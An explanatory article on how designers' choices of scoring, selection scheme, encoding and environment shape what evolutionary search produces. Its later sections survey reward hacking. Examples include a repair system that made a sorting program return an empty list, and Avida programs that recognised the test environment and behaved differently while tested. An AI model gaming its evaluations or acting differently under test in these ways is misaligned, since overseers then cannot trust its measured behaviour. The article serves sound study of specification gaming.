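# How designer-chosen objectives steer open-ended search in evolutionary computation

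## What does a designer choose when setting up an evolutionary search?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that finds designs by imitating biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, which may be robot bodies, timetables, lenses or other programs. It copies some of them with small changes, tests the copies, and uses the better ones as parents for the next round. Engineers have used this method since the 1960s, mainly on problems where they can recognise a good answer but don't know how to derive one. Biologists use similar programs to study evolution itself, because they can simulate thousands of generations quickly and keep a complete record of ancestry.

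The designer, meaning the person or team that sets up the search, chooses the conditions under which candidates breed instead of drawing the robot or writing the timetable. This involves many decisions besides what to reward.

### The loop

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution can run in any medium that provides the replication, variation and selection it needs. Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot that walks far. The program copies the descriptions of some robots, changes the copies at random, builds the new robots in a physics simulator and measures how far each one gets before falling. It then repeats the process with the robots that travelled farthest.

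*Environmental influences on evolvable robots* (Miras, Ferrante and colleagues, 2020) describes a search on simulated modular robots that illustrates each step. The genotype is the heritable description that the program copies. Here it is a small grammar, a set of rewriting rules that the program applies three times to grow a string of building instructions. The phenotype is what those instructions build, in this case a body of at most 15 blocks, joints and touch sensors, with a neural network to drive the joints. Variation operators make new genotypes from old ones. Mutation adds, deletes or swaps one symbol in one rule, and crossover assembles a child from whole rules taken from two parents.

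A fitness function then gives each robot a score. Miras and colleagues based the score on speed in one direction. They divided negative speeds by ten, so that a robot that slid backwards while trying to climb did not score much lower than one that took fewer risks, and they gave any robot that did not move a fixed score of −0.1. The program chose each parent by binary tournament, drawing two robots at random and taking the better one. Each generation added 50 children to the 100 existing robots, and further tournaments cut the total back to 100. A run ended after 100 generations and 5,050 evaluations.

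Researchers often picture such a search as a walk over a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype is a point on the ground, its neighbours are the genotypes one small change away, and its height is its score. A local optimum is a hilltop that is not the highest, where no small change improves the candidate but better ones exist elsewhere. Miras and colleagues describe their populations passing through a local optimum on a floor tilted by five degrees. Robots that tried to climb risked sliding down, and by about the tenth generation the population had filled with tiny robots that hardly moved. The penalty for standing still applied only at a speed of exactly zero, so robots that crept forward escaped it. Larger, more mobile robots took over in later generations.

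### The choices, and what each does to a walking robot

The designer of a walking robot has to choose a scoring function, a selection scheme, an encoding (how a genotype describes a phenotype), variation operators, an environment and a stopping rule. Many searches also need a behaviour descriptor and an archive.

Small changes to the score can produce robots with different bodies and gaits while barely affecting performance. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubes of simulated muscle and supporting tissue, and scored them on the distance they covered. In some runs they penalized robots for the number of cubes, the amount of muscle or the connections between cubes. Under the penalty on cubes, a robot that filled 400 of its 1,000 possible cubes had its distance multiplied by 0.6. Robots covered roughly equal distances under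 all the schemes, although the penalty on muscle slowed them somewhat. That penalty also led to robots with more passive tissue. Three gaits (bouncing, jumping and a kind of flapping) appeared in runs with a penalty but in none of the 35 runs without one. The researchers classified the gaits by eye, though they published every evolved robot so that others could check.

The selection scheme determines how strongly the search favours higher-scoring candidates, which researchers call selection pressure. Strong pressure causes trouble when bodies and controllers evolve together. A robot whose body has just changed usually walks worse, because its controller suits the old body, and strict selection discards it before the controller can adapt. In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) tried temporarily relaxing selection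 on robots with newly altered bodies. They regard this as one of many steps still needed.

The encoding determines which robots the search can easily find. In the soft-robot study, one encoding listed five values for each of 1,000 positions. The other was a small network of mathematical functions that took in a position's coordinates and returned a material. These functions included repeating sine waves and symmetrical bell curves, so the network tended to produce large patches of one tissue that contracted together. Robots from the list encoding looked like random scatterings of material and barely improved in 1,000 generations, under the same score and physics. However, the two encodings also ran under different evolutionary algorithms, and Cheney and colleagues credit part of the network's success to its algorithm. Encodings can also differ in ways that don't show while the task stays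 the same. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) compared several encodings for the gaits of a six-legged robot and found similar scores but unequal capacity to adapt to new situations.

A genotype can also be a computer program. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), it is Python code whose output lists a robot's joints and muscles and how they connect. Random edits mostly break code, so the choice of variation operator matters a great deal. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to propose the edits instead, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for walking robots. A language model can also make much larger changes than ordinary mutation, which alters one part at a time. According to *RoboMorph* (2024), it may replace a four-legged body with a six-legged one in a single generation. That study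 did not include a search with ordinary mutation for comparison, so it cannot show how much the larger changes help.

On the flat floor, the robots of Miras and colleagues evolved long bodies with few limbs and mostly rolled. On the tilted floor, with nothing else changed, they stayed smaller, evolved more limbs, and rowed or dragged themselves uphill at about a third of the speed. Of the several environments the team tried, only these two led to different robots; the same type kept evolving in the others. Studies of other physical conditions have also found effects on what evolves. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) reports that when a real four-legged robot evolved on two surfaces, one surface led to longer legs and higher top speeds. In *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (2017), the way simulated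 robots moved depended on the stiffness of their flesh. The softest collapsed under their own weight, stiffer ones crawled or bounced, and the stiffest stood upright and walked.

A behaviour descriptor is a short set of numbers that records what a candidate does rather than how well it does it. An archive stores past candidates, often sorted by those numbers. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) described each gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time that each leg touched the ground. Five levels for each of six legs make 15,625 combinations, and the search kept the fastest gait it found for each. It filled about 13,000 of them, whereas a search for the single fastest gait would have produced only one gait. When the researchers shortened, removed or cut power to legs, the robot tried gaits from the archive and typically took about a minute, and some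 eight attempts, to find one that worked. The exact descriptor mattered less than one might expect, since six measures picked at random from 63 gave qualitatively similar results.

Even the stopping rule can affect which design the designer ends up with. *Leveraging Evolutionary Algorithms for Feasible Hexapod Locomotion Across Uneven Terrain* (2022) evolved gaits for a six-legged robot crossing uneven ground and obstacles. The best gait appeared in generation 8, after which scores fell sharply. Stopping at generation 10 would have missed a gait from generation 23 that scored within 5% of the best but had very different settings, probably because it came from another peak in the fitness landscape.

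### Selection without a score

In all these searches, a program computes a score and breeds from the highest scorers, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. Lehman and colleagues, in their 2018 collection, contrast this with a mode closer to natural selection, which has no target and no fitness function. In this mode, self-copying programs share a limited supply of memory and processor time, and only those that copy themselves fast enough persist. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that the only pressure in Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, was for rapid self-copying. Its programs grew shorter because short programs take less time to copy. The designer of such a world sets no score but still chooses the instruction set, the mutation rate and the supply of resources.

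Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, falls between the two modes. It has since become the most widely used platform for research on digital evolution, according to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*. As in Tierra, Avida's programs must copy themselves to persist, but they can also gain extra processor time by performing certain tasks. The extra time lets them copy themselves faster, so natural selection favors programs that perform those tasks. The designer steers the search by choosing which tasks to reward and how much processor time each one earns.

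For example, each population in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) began as 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written ancestor program, one per cell of a grid. Fifteen of the ancestor's 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for mutations to build something. Copying the ancestor introduced an average of 0.225 mutations. Each new program went at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it and replaced whatever was there. Runs lasted 100,000 time units, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

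Programs received energy at a faster rate for performing any of nine logic functions, operations that combine strings of ones and zeros. The reward doubled with each additional elementary operation in the minimum needed to perform the function. The simplest functions doubled a program's rate of energy supply, and the hardest, EQU, which marks every position where two strings agree, multiplied it by 32. Each program could receive the reward for a given function only once.

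When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tested more genotypes on average (about 21 million against 12 million). When they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. So the evolution of EQU depended on rewards for simpler functions, but no single one of those rewards was essential.

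### Intended objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives

Lenski and colleagues could state exactly what they rewarded, but what a designer rewards is separate from what the designer hopes to get. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels, including the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. The ideal objective, or more plainly the intended objective, is what the designer hopes the search will produce. It includes things nobody writes down, such as that the result should do no harm. The explicit incentives are what the running algorithm actually rewards with survival or offspring.

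Agent incentives are whatever the agents produced by the search come to pursue, and they arise only when those agents can learn. Humans are the standard example. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and it produced humans with hunger and sexual desire. These drives served as proxies for survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment, but satisfying them may not promote either where food is plentiful and birth control exists. The rolling and rowing robots described above have no agent incentives because their controllers do not learn.

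In directed search, the designer has a particular product in mind and usually translates the intended objective directly into the explicit incentive. A designer who wants a robot that walks far rewards distance. This can still lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the designer intended. Virtual creatures that the computer artist Karl Sims bred for speed over the ground in 1994, for example, grew tall and fell over instead of walking. But the designer can see this kind of failure by watching the winner.

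Open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and interesting results without a final target, allows no such translation. The designer hopes for inventions that nobody has yet described, and so cannot score candidates by their closeness to them. The designer can instead guess which conditions make a system inventive, so Ecoffet and colleagues treat the explicit incentive here as a speculative hypothesis about creative forces. They illustrate this by imagining that biological evolution had been set up to produce intelligence. Intelligence is not part of evolution's incentive, which is to survive and reproduce, and human intelligence arose on one branch while a great many others led elsewhere.

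The Avida experiment gives a small-scale reason to reward more than the exact result a designer wants. Rewarding only EQU was the most literal way to pursue EQU, and it was the one that failed. Indirect rewards, however, give the designer less control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives for a whole system of innovation but does not specify any of its products. Changes to the starting conditions then affect the results through long chains of interaction among the evolving candidates. They say the existing evidence allows no firm conclusion about whether a designer can steer reliably through such chains.

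## How does selection turn a score into an outcome?

Even a well-chosen score has no effect until a selection scheme converts it into numbers of offspring. Suppose three robots walk 10, 11 and 100 metres. One common scheme makes the third robot about nine times as likely to reproduce as the second. Another uses only their ranking by distance. Over many generations, the two schemes can produce different populations.

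### Size or order

Fitness-proportionate selection, one of the earliest schemes, gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The three robots therefore have chances of 8%, 9% and 83%. These chances depend on where the designer puts zero as well as on how far the robots walk. If the designer measures from a line 1,000 metres further back, the scores become 1,010, 1,011 and 1,100, and the chances become 32%, 32% and 35%, so selection barely favours the best robot even though all three walk as far as before.

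The same problem arises when a designer converts errors into scores. In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) gave a program with total error e a fitness of 1/(1 + e). Under that formula, cutting the error from 1 to 0 doubles a program's chance of reproducing, while cutting it from 11 to 10 raises the chance by about 9%.

Chance also affects how many copies each candidate leaves. The usual procedure draws parents one at a time, as if spinning a roulette wheel with a slot for each candidate, so a candidate that should leave two copies on average may leave none or five. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes an alternative that spins the wheel once and selects all the parents at evenly spaced points around it, which keeps each candidate's number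 of copies within one of its expected number.

Rank, truncation and tournament selection use only the order of the scores. Rank selection sorts the population and bases each candidate's chance of selection on its position in the list. In the linear version, the chance falls by equal steps from the best candidate to the worst, and the best gets at most two copies on average. Truncation selection keeps a fixed number of top candidates and gives each the same number of offspring. Tournament selection draws a group of candidates and makes the best one a parent. Miras and colleagues used pairs of robots, but the groups can be larger. Adding 1,000 metres to every robot's distance, or squaring every distance, would not affect any of these schemes. Goldberg and Deb showed in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* that linear ranking at its strongest setting gives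 candidates the same expected number of copies as tournaments of size 2.

Using only the order of the scores discards the size of the gaps between them. The third robot's 89-metre lead counts the same as a one-centimetre lead, which might be a measurement error. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg developed a model that predicts a tournament's selection pressure from its size and the noise in the scores.

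### Strength and speed

Animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the equation R = h²S. The response, R, is the change in the population's average score. The selection differential, S, is how far the parents' average lies above the population's. Heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that the offspring inherit. If the parents average 10 points above the population and their offspring average 5 points above it, h² is 0.5.

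The selection differential is itself a product, S = I·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and I is the selection intensity, which depends on the scheme. When scores follow a bell curve, a tournament's intensity is the average number of standard deviations by which its winner exceeds the mean. This is 0.56 for the better of two random candidates and 1.54 for the best of ten. With σ = 10 and h² = 0.5, the population's mean score should rise by about 2.8 points per generation at tournament size 2 and 7.7 at size 10.

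For fitness-proportionate selection, the gain S equals σ² divided by the average score. If the average is 100, the same population gains only half a point per generation. Adding 1,000 to every score cuts the gain to about 0.05. Proportionate selection therefore tends to weaken as a search succeeds, because the average rises while the scores bunch together.

Goldberg and Deb instead measured speed by takeover time, the number of generations before copies of the best candidate fill the population when only selection and copying occur. In a tournament with s entrants, an inferior candidate can win only if all the entrants are inferior. So if inferior candidates make up a share Q of one generation, they make up Q^s of the next. A population of n that begins with one best candidate will have one inferior candidate left after about (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s generations.

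In a population of 1,000, tournament selection alone takes about 13 generations to fill the population with copies of the best candidate when tournaments have 2 entrants, and about 4 when they have 10. Under proportionate selection, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 6,900 generations, because the last rivals score almost as much as the best candidate.

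When takeover is faster, fewer candidates contribute to the next generation. Gulayeva and colleagues credit Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele (1996) with a measure called loss of diversity, the proportion of candidates that do not reproduce. Blickle and Thiele's formula for tournaments is s^(−1/(s−1)) − s^(−s/(s−1)), but it leaves out the effect of chance on which candidates are drawn. The last row of the table includes that effect, for a large population in which the program draws entrants afresh for each tournament.

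| | Tournament size 2 | Tournament size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| Gain per generation (σ = 10, h² = 0.5) | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Takeover time (n = 1,000) | 12.8 generations | 3.8 generations |
| Loss of diversity, Blickle and Thiele's formula | 25% | 70% |
| Loss of diversity, with luck included | 43% | 73% |

The takeover formula covers only copying among candidates that already exist, so 13 generations is not an estimate of how long a real search takes to find the best possible design. Goldberg and Deb recommend the formula as a guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main source of new designs. The formula also uses averages and ignores chance variation. In the first generation of size-2 tournaments, there is a 13.5% chance that 2,000 random draws will miss the best of 1,000 candidates. Many designers guard against this by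 copying the best candidate straight into the next generation.

Choosing which candidates to remove also adds selection pressure. Genitor, a system that Darrell Whitley described in 1989, adds one new candidate at a time and removes the worst. Goldberg and Deb calculated that even if Genitor chose parents without regard to their scores, copies of the best candidate would initially multiply by about 2.7 per generation. Under size-2 tournaments, they at most double. Goldberg and Deb suspect that this pressure made populations lose variety too early, and that Whitley used large or multiple populations to compensate.

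Rudolph argues in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* that takeover time alone is a poor basis for choosing a scheme. The paper studies schemes that replace one candidate at a time. Removing the worst member of the population leads to takeover almost as fast as a tournament in which the best of four candidates replaces the worst of the four. But during takeover, inferior candidates make up half the population on average under tournaments of any size, and about 77% of a population of 100 when the worst member is removed each time. The larger share leaves more candidates from which something new might come, although Rudolph cautions that counting them is only a rough measure of diversity.

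### What a summed score hides

Many problems have more than one criterion. A robot may need to be fast and economical, and a program may have to pass dozens of tests. The simplest approach is to add the results together into one score and use any of the schemes above. Suppose program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, B passes tests 1 and 2, and C passes only test 4. Their totals are 3, 2 and 1.

In a size-2 tournament where the same program may be drawn twice, A wins if it is drawn at least once, which has a probability of 5/9. B wins with probability 3/9 and C with probability 1/9. B is therefore three times as likely to reproduce as C, although A solves every test that B solves. C may have the only code in the population that solves test 4, but its total score doesn't show which tests it solves.

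Pareto selection compares candidates criterion by criterion. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and they have priority as parents. Nondominated sorting, a common version, sets this front aside, finds the next front among the remaining candidates, and repeats until every candidate has a rank. Within each front, it favours candidates that differ from the rest.

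Pareto selection works less well with many criteria because one candidate rarely dominates another. If the criteria are unrelated, the chance that one random candidate beats another on all of them is one in four for two criteria and about one in a thousand for ten. Almost every candidate is then on the Pareto front, so selection can hardly distinguish between them.

Lexicase selection uses the tests one at a time. To choose a parent, it shuffles the tests, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random. In the example, C wins when test 4 comes first, which has a probability of 1/4. A wins the remaining 3/4 of the time. B never wins, because it ties with A on tests 1, 2 and 4 and loses to A on test 3.

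Lexicase selection can favor a program with a worse average error. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ε-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five programs and four tests. One program had an average error of 2.75 but was the best on one test, and lexicase selected it 33% of the time, more than any other. Another program tied for the lowest average error, 2.5, but lexicase never selected it. Size-2 tournaments selected the first program 12% of the time and the second 28%.

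With lexicase, the designer must still decide how much each criterion counts. If the test suite contains three copies of test 4, C's chance of being selected rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because half the time a copy of that test comes first. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) found in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* that heavy duplication can make it harder for lexicase to improve and keep specialists, candidates that excel on a few tests.

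Lexicase also does not select compromises. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, give the example of choosing a car for quality and low cost. Most buyers want something in between, but lexicase would select only the best car or the cheapest one. A Pareto scheme can keep the cars in between.

Continuous scores are also a problem because they rarely tie. Two robots almost never walk exactly the same distance, so the first criterion in the shuffled order usually determines which candidate is selected. A variant called ε-lexicase selection keeps every candidate whose score is within a small margin, ε, of the best. In the version that La Cava and colleagues tested, ε depends on how widely the population's results vary on each criterion, so it shrinks as the results converge.

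### How the schemes perform on simple test problems

Practical problems mix many difficulties, which makes it hard to tell why a selection scheme succeeds or fails. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria, 2022) therefore introduces eight artificial problems that isolate particular difficulties. Each candidate was a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100, all starting below 1. Populations of 512 evolved for 50,000 generations through small mutations alone, with 50 runs for each scheme on each problem. Truncation kept the top eight candidates, and tournaments had eight entrants.

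On the simplest problem, every number counted and higher was better. Truncation, tournament and lexicase selection all raised every number to at least 99 in every run, with truncation the fastest and lexicase the slowest. The breeder's equation would predict truncation's lead over tournaments, since keeping 8 candidates out of 512 gives a selection intensity of about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for tournaments of eight.

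The order changed when only the largest number in each list counted. No candidate could then do well on more than one of the 100 criteria, so a population needed 100 kinds of specialist to reach every peak. The study's online supplement, *Chapter 4 Contradictory objectives results*, gives the median number of peaks that each scheme held at the end:

| Scheme | Peaks held, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nondominated sorting | 86 |
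| Lexicase | 38 |
| Fitness sharing (by phenotype) | 4 |
| Tournament | 1 |
| Truncation | 1 |
| Novelty search | 0 |

Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score when many others resemble it. Novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike any seen before, produced candidates on nearly all 100 slopes, but none reached the top. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the problem suits nondominated sorting unusually well because each peak is an equally good point on the Pareto front.

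Keeping several kinds of candidate can also help a designer who wants only one good result. Another of the problems had 100 paths that looked alike at first, but only one led to the highest score. Tournament and truncation selection soon moved the whole population onto a single path, which had roughly a 1% chance of being the right one. Lexicase selection kept candidates on many paths and consistently reached high scores, although no scheme solved the problem completely.

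But lexicase failed when the researchers cut valleys into the slopes, so that a candidate had to get worse before it could get better. This is a simple form of deception, in which following rising fitness leads search away from the goal. Lexicase did worse than every other scheme. The researchers describe it in the abstract as worse than random search, but their statistical tests showed no difference between lexicase and choosing parents at random. Lexicase always keeps the best performer on each test, so it cannot favour a candidate partway across a valley. Fitness sharing crossed the most valleys, because a candidate alone in a valley can outscore one on a crowded peak.

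Shahbandegan and Dolson later showed that lexicase held 38 peaks largely because of its population size. When every criterion conflicts with every other, a specialist becomes a parent only if its own criterion comes first in the shuffle, which happens with probability 1/D if there are D kinds of specialist. A population of N selects N parents per generation, so a specialist's chance of lasting G generations is (1 − (1 − 1/D)^N)^G. For N = 512 and G = 50,000, there is an even chance that all D kinds survive when D is about 35, close to the 38 in the experiment. By the same formula, holding all 100 peaks would take a population of about 1,600.

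A larger population uses up a fixed computing budget in fewer generations. Hernandez, Saini and Moore gave every lexicase run the same number of test evaluations, which allowed 300,000 generations for a population of 50 but only 3,000 for a population of 5,000. Smaller populations tended to climb a single fitness slope better, and larger ones tended to keep more specialists.

A population that is too small can stop the search entirely. Shahbandegan and Dolson modelled a problem in which any gain on one criterion lowered the score on all the others. When the population was too small for the number of criteria, each new specialist died out before it could improve, and ordinary lexicase could not have left its starting point even with unlimited time. When the population was large enough, it performed well despite the conflict. The ε version generally needed larger populations, although adjusting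 the margin to the spread of scores helped.

### Survival of the flattest

All these schemes judge a candidate by its own performance. Whether its lineage survives also depends on how well its descendants perform, and most of them may carry mutations. A candidate that performs superbly but whose mutated copies all fail can lose to a mediocre one whose mutated copies still work.

In *Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates Leads to Survival of the Flattest* (2001), Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang and colleagues showed that a self-copying program can lose to one that copies itself more slowly if the mutation rate is high enough. They started from 40 ancestor programs in Avida and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast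 as the most common program from the high-mutation population. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster program won at low rates and the slower one won at high rates.

The faster programs occupied tall, narrow peaks on the fitness landscape, where almost any mutation sharply reduced fitness. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter regions, where mutations did less harm, so researchers call the effect "survival of the flattest".

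A simplified calculation shows how the switch happens. Suppose a program copies itself at rate w, each copy carries U mutations on average, and a share d of mutations are fatal. Working copies then appear at a rate of w·e^(−Ud). Suppose also that the fast program has w = 1.5 and d = 0.8, while the slow one has w = 1 and d = 0.4. At half a mutation per copy, the fast program produces working copies at a rate of 1.01, compared with 0.82 for the slow one. At two mutations per copy, the slow program's rate is higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.30. The two rates are equal at about one mutation per copy, so a designer who raises the mutation rate to speed up a search may also change which design wins.

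## Why do evolved solutions satisfy the score but miss the intent?

Mutation affects which of two existing designs wins and also determines which designs a search finds. Many designs that would score well are not what the designer meant.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the program's output was in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced a program that passed the tests by always returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

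A vast number of programs would pass that check, but very few of them sort. One returns nothing, another always returns the number 7, and another always prints 1, 2, 3. Far more edits will also break a program than repair it, so a search that tries random edits and keeps whatever passes will probably reach a useless program first.

### Which high scorers turn up first

Some designs are far easier for evolution to reach than others, even when none of them is a cheat. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots with two light sensors, rewarding them for reaching a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Instead, many of the robots spun in lopsided circles that drifted towards the light. Lehman and colleagues report that an extremely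 large share of the possible controllers made the robots spin, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance between the two wheels.

Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, measured this kind of imbalance in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate natural selection. Nine whole numbers determine each figure. Within a fixed range, the 46 million possible combinations produce about 10 million distinct figures. Some figures come from around 100,000 combinations each, but about 9 million come from only two combinations each. In a simulated population of 2,000 where every figure was equally fit, one common figure averaged about seven copies per generation, while a rare one appeared twice in 100,000 generations.

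They then made two figures fitter than the starting one, with the fitter of the two harder to reach by mutation. Over a range of fitness values, the less fit figure took over first because mutation produced it more often. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) had already described this effect in models of RNA folding.

A new mutant with a small advantage s usually dies out by chance, and spreads with a probability of only about 2s. If one design arises 100 times as often as another but has a tenth of the advantage, it is about ten times as likely to spread first. Martin and colleagues were not studying exploits, but an exploit that is easy to reach would also be more likely to spread first. Such an exploit often scores higher than the intended solution as well.

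### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an evolutionary search, the regularity is the link between the score and the intended objective. That link may hold well among the designs the designer has in mind but fail among those that selection favours.

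*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most here. In the regressional form, the score is an imperfect guide to the goal everywhere, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimization leads to unusual cases where the score no longer tracks the goal. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the score can look reliable until selection becomes strong.

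A designer who raises the minimum score can get much worse candidates if a few of them exploit a loophole. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals true quality, except that one candidate in 10,000 uses a loophole worth 10 extra points. Among candidates that score above 3, about 93% don't use the loophole, and the average true quality is about 3. Among those that score above 5, about 350 use the loophole for every one that doesn't, and the average true quality is close to 0.

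How raising the score affects the intended goal depends on how the gap between the two is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not too rare. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the simplifying assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and found that this did not change the nature of the effect when both had short tails.

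Heredity adds to the problem. A designer who samples candidates at random finds ones that exploit a loophole only as often as they occur, but in evolutionary search, such a candidate passes the exploit to its offspring. At the takeover speed calculated earlier for size-2 tournaments, its copies would fill a population of 1,000 in about 13 generations.

### Where the loopholes are

Most documented cases of reward hacking in evolutionary computation come from the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. In its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gather similar cases from across machine learning and divide reward hacking into cases where the score is flawed and cases where the environment lets an agent bypass the challenge. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but the distinction suggests whether to change the score or the environment.

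Karl Sims's score for simulated creatures was flawed because it rewarded falling over as well as walking. Sims measured each creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, some creatures grew tall and fell over, and some even somersaulted as they fell to travel further. A rigid pole that falls about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its length, so every small increase in height adds some distance. A walking gait needs several joints to coordinate before it gains anything comparable. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature fall and settle before he began measuring.

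Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a tower standing still would earn nothing. Scores for some creatures rose almost tenfold. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The second score no longer rewarded motionless towers, but it rewarded falling instead of jumping. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a third score.

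Faults in a simulator can make impossible designs look good. A physics simulator calculates movement in small time steps. The one that Cheney and colleagues used for their soft robots took longer steps for robots with fewer cells because it treated them as more stable. In some early runs, robots evolved to have just a few cells. During one long step, the lowest cells could sink below the floor before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, which gave the robots extra energy, and they vibrated quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed the time-step calculation and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

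In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller had to stop the plane while putting little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked with so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. According to Lehman and colleagues, the discovery led to proposals for using evolution to find bugs in software, and this work helped to found the field of search-based software engineering.

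A candidate can also score well by exploiting an accidental pattern in the test instead of doing what the designer intended. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second item without identifying any of them. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

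In an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, programs passed a test they should have failed because the test differed from the setting it was meant to represent. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand mutation while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system therefore paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly outside the test.

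Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because programs now performed the tasks that earned extra processor time only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still earn the extra time afterwards. The system tested only new mutants, so once a program passed by luck, its exact copies were not tested. Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population, and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

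### Inventions from the same freedom

A search that isn't limited by the designer's expectations can also find solutions that the designer welcomes. Lehman and colleagues put these in a separate category. It includes the spinning robots because they coped better than the textbook design with higher speeds and with differences between individual robots, and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

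Cully and colleagues' archive of gaits for a six-legged robot had a place for a gait in which no foot touches the ground, which they assumed would stay empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another case, Babak Hodjat's system produced a set of rules that seemed too small to solve its problem. He suspected a bug and tested the rules on every possible input, but they were always right. They relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

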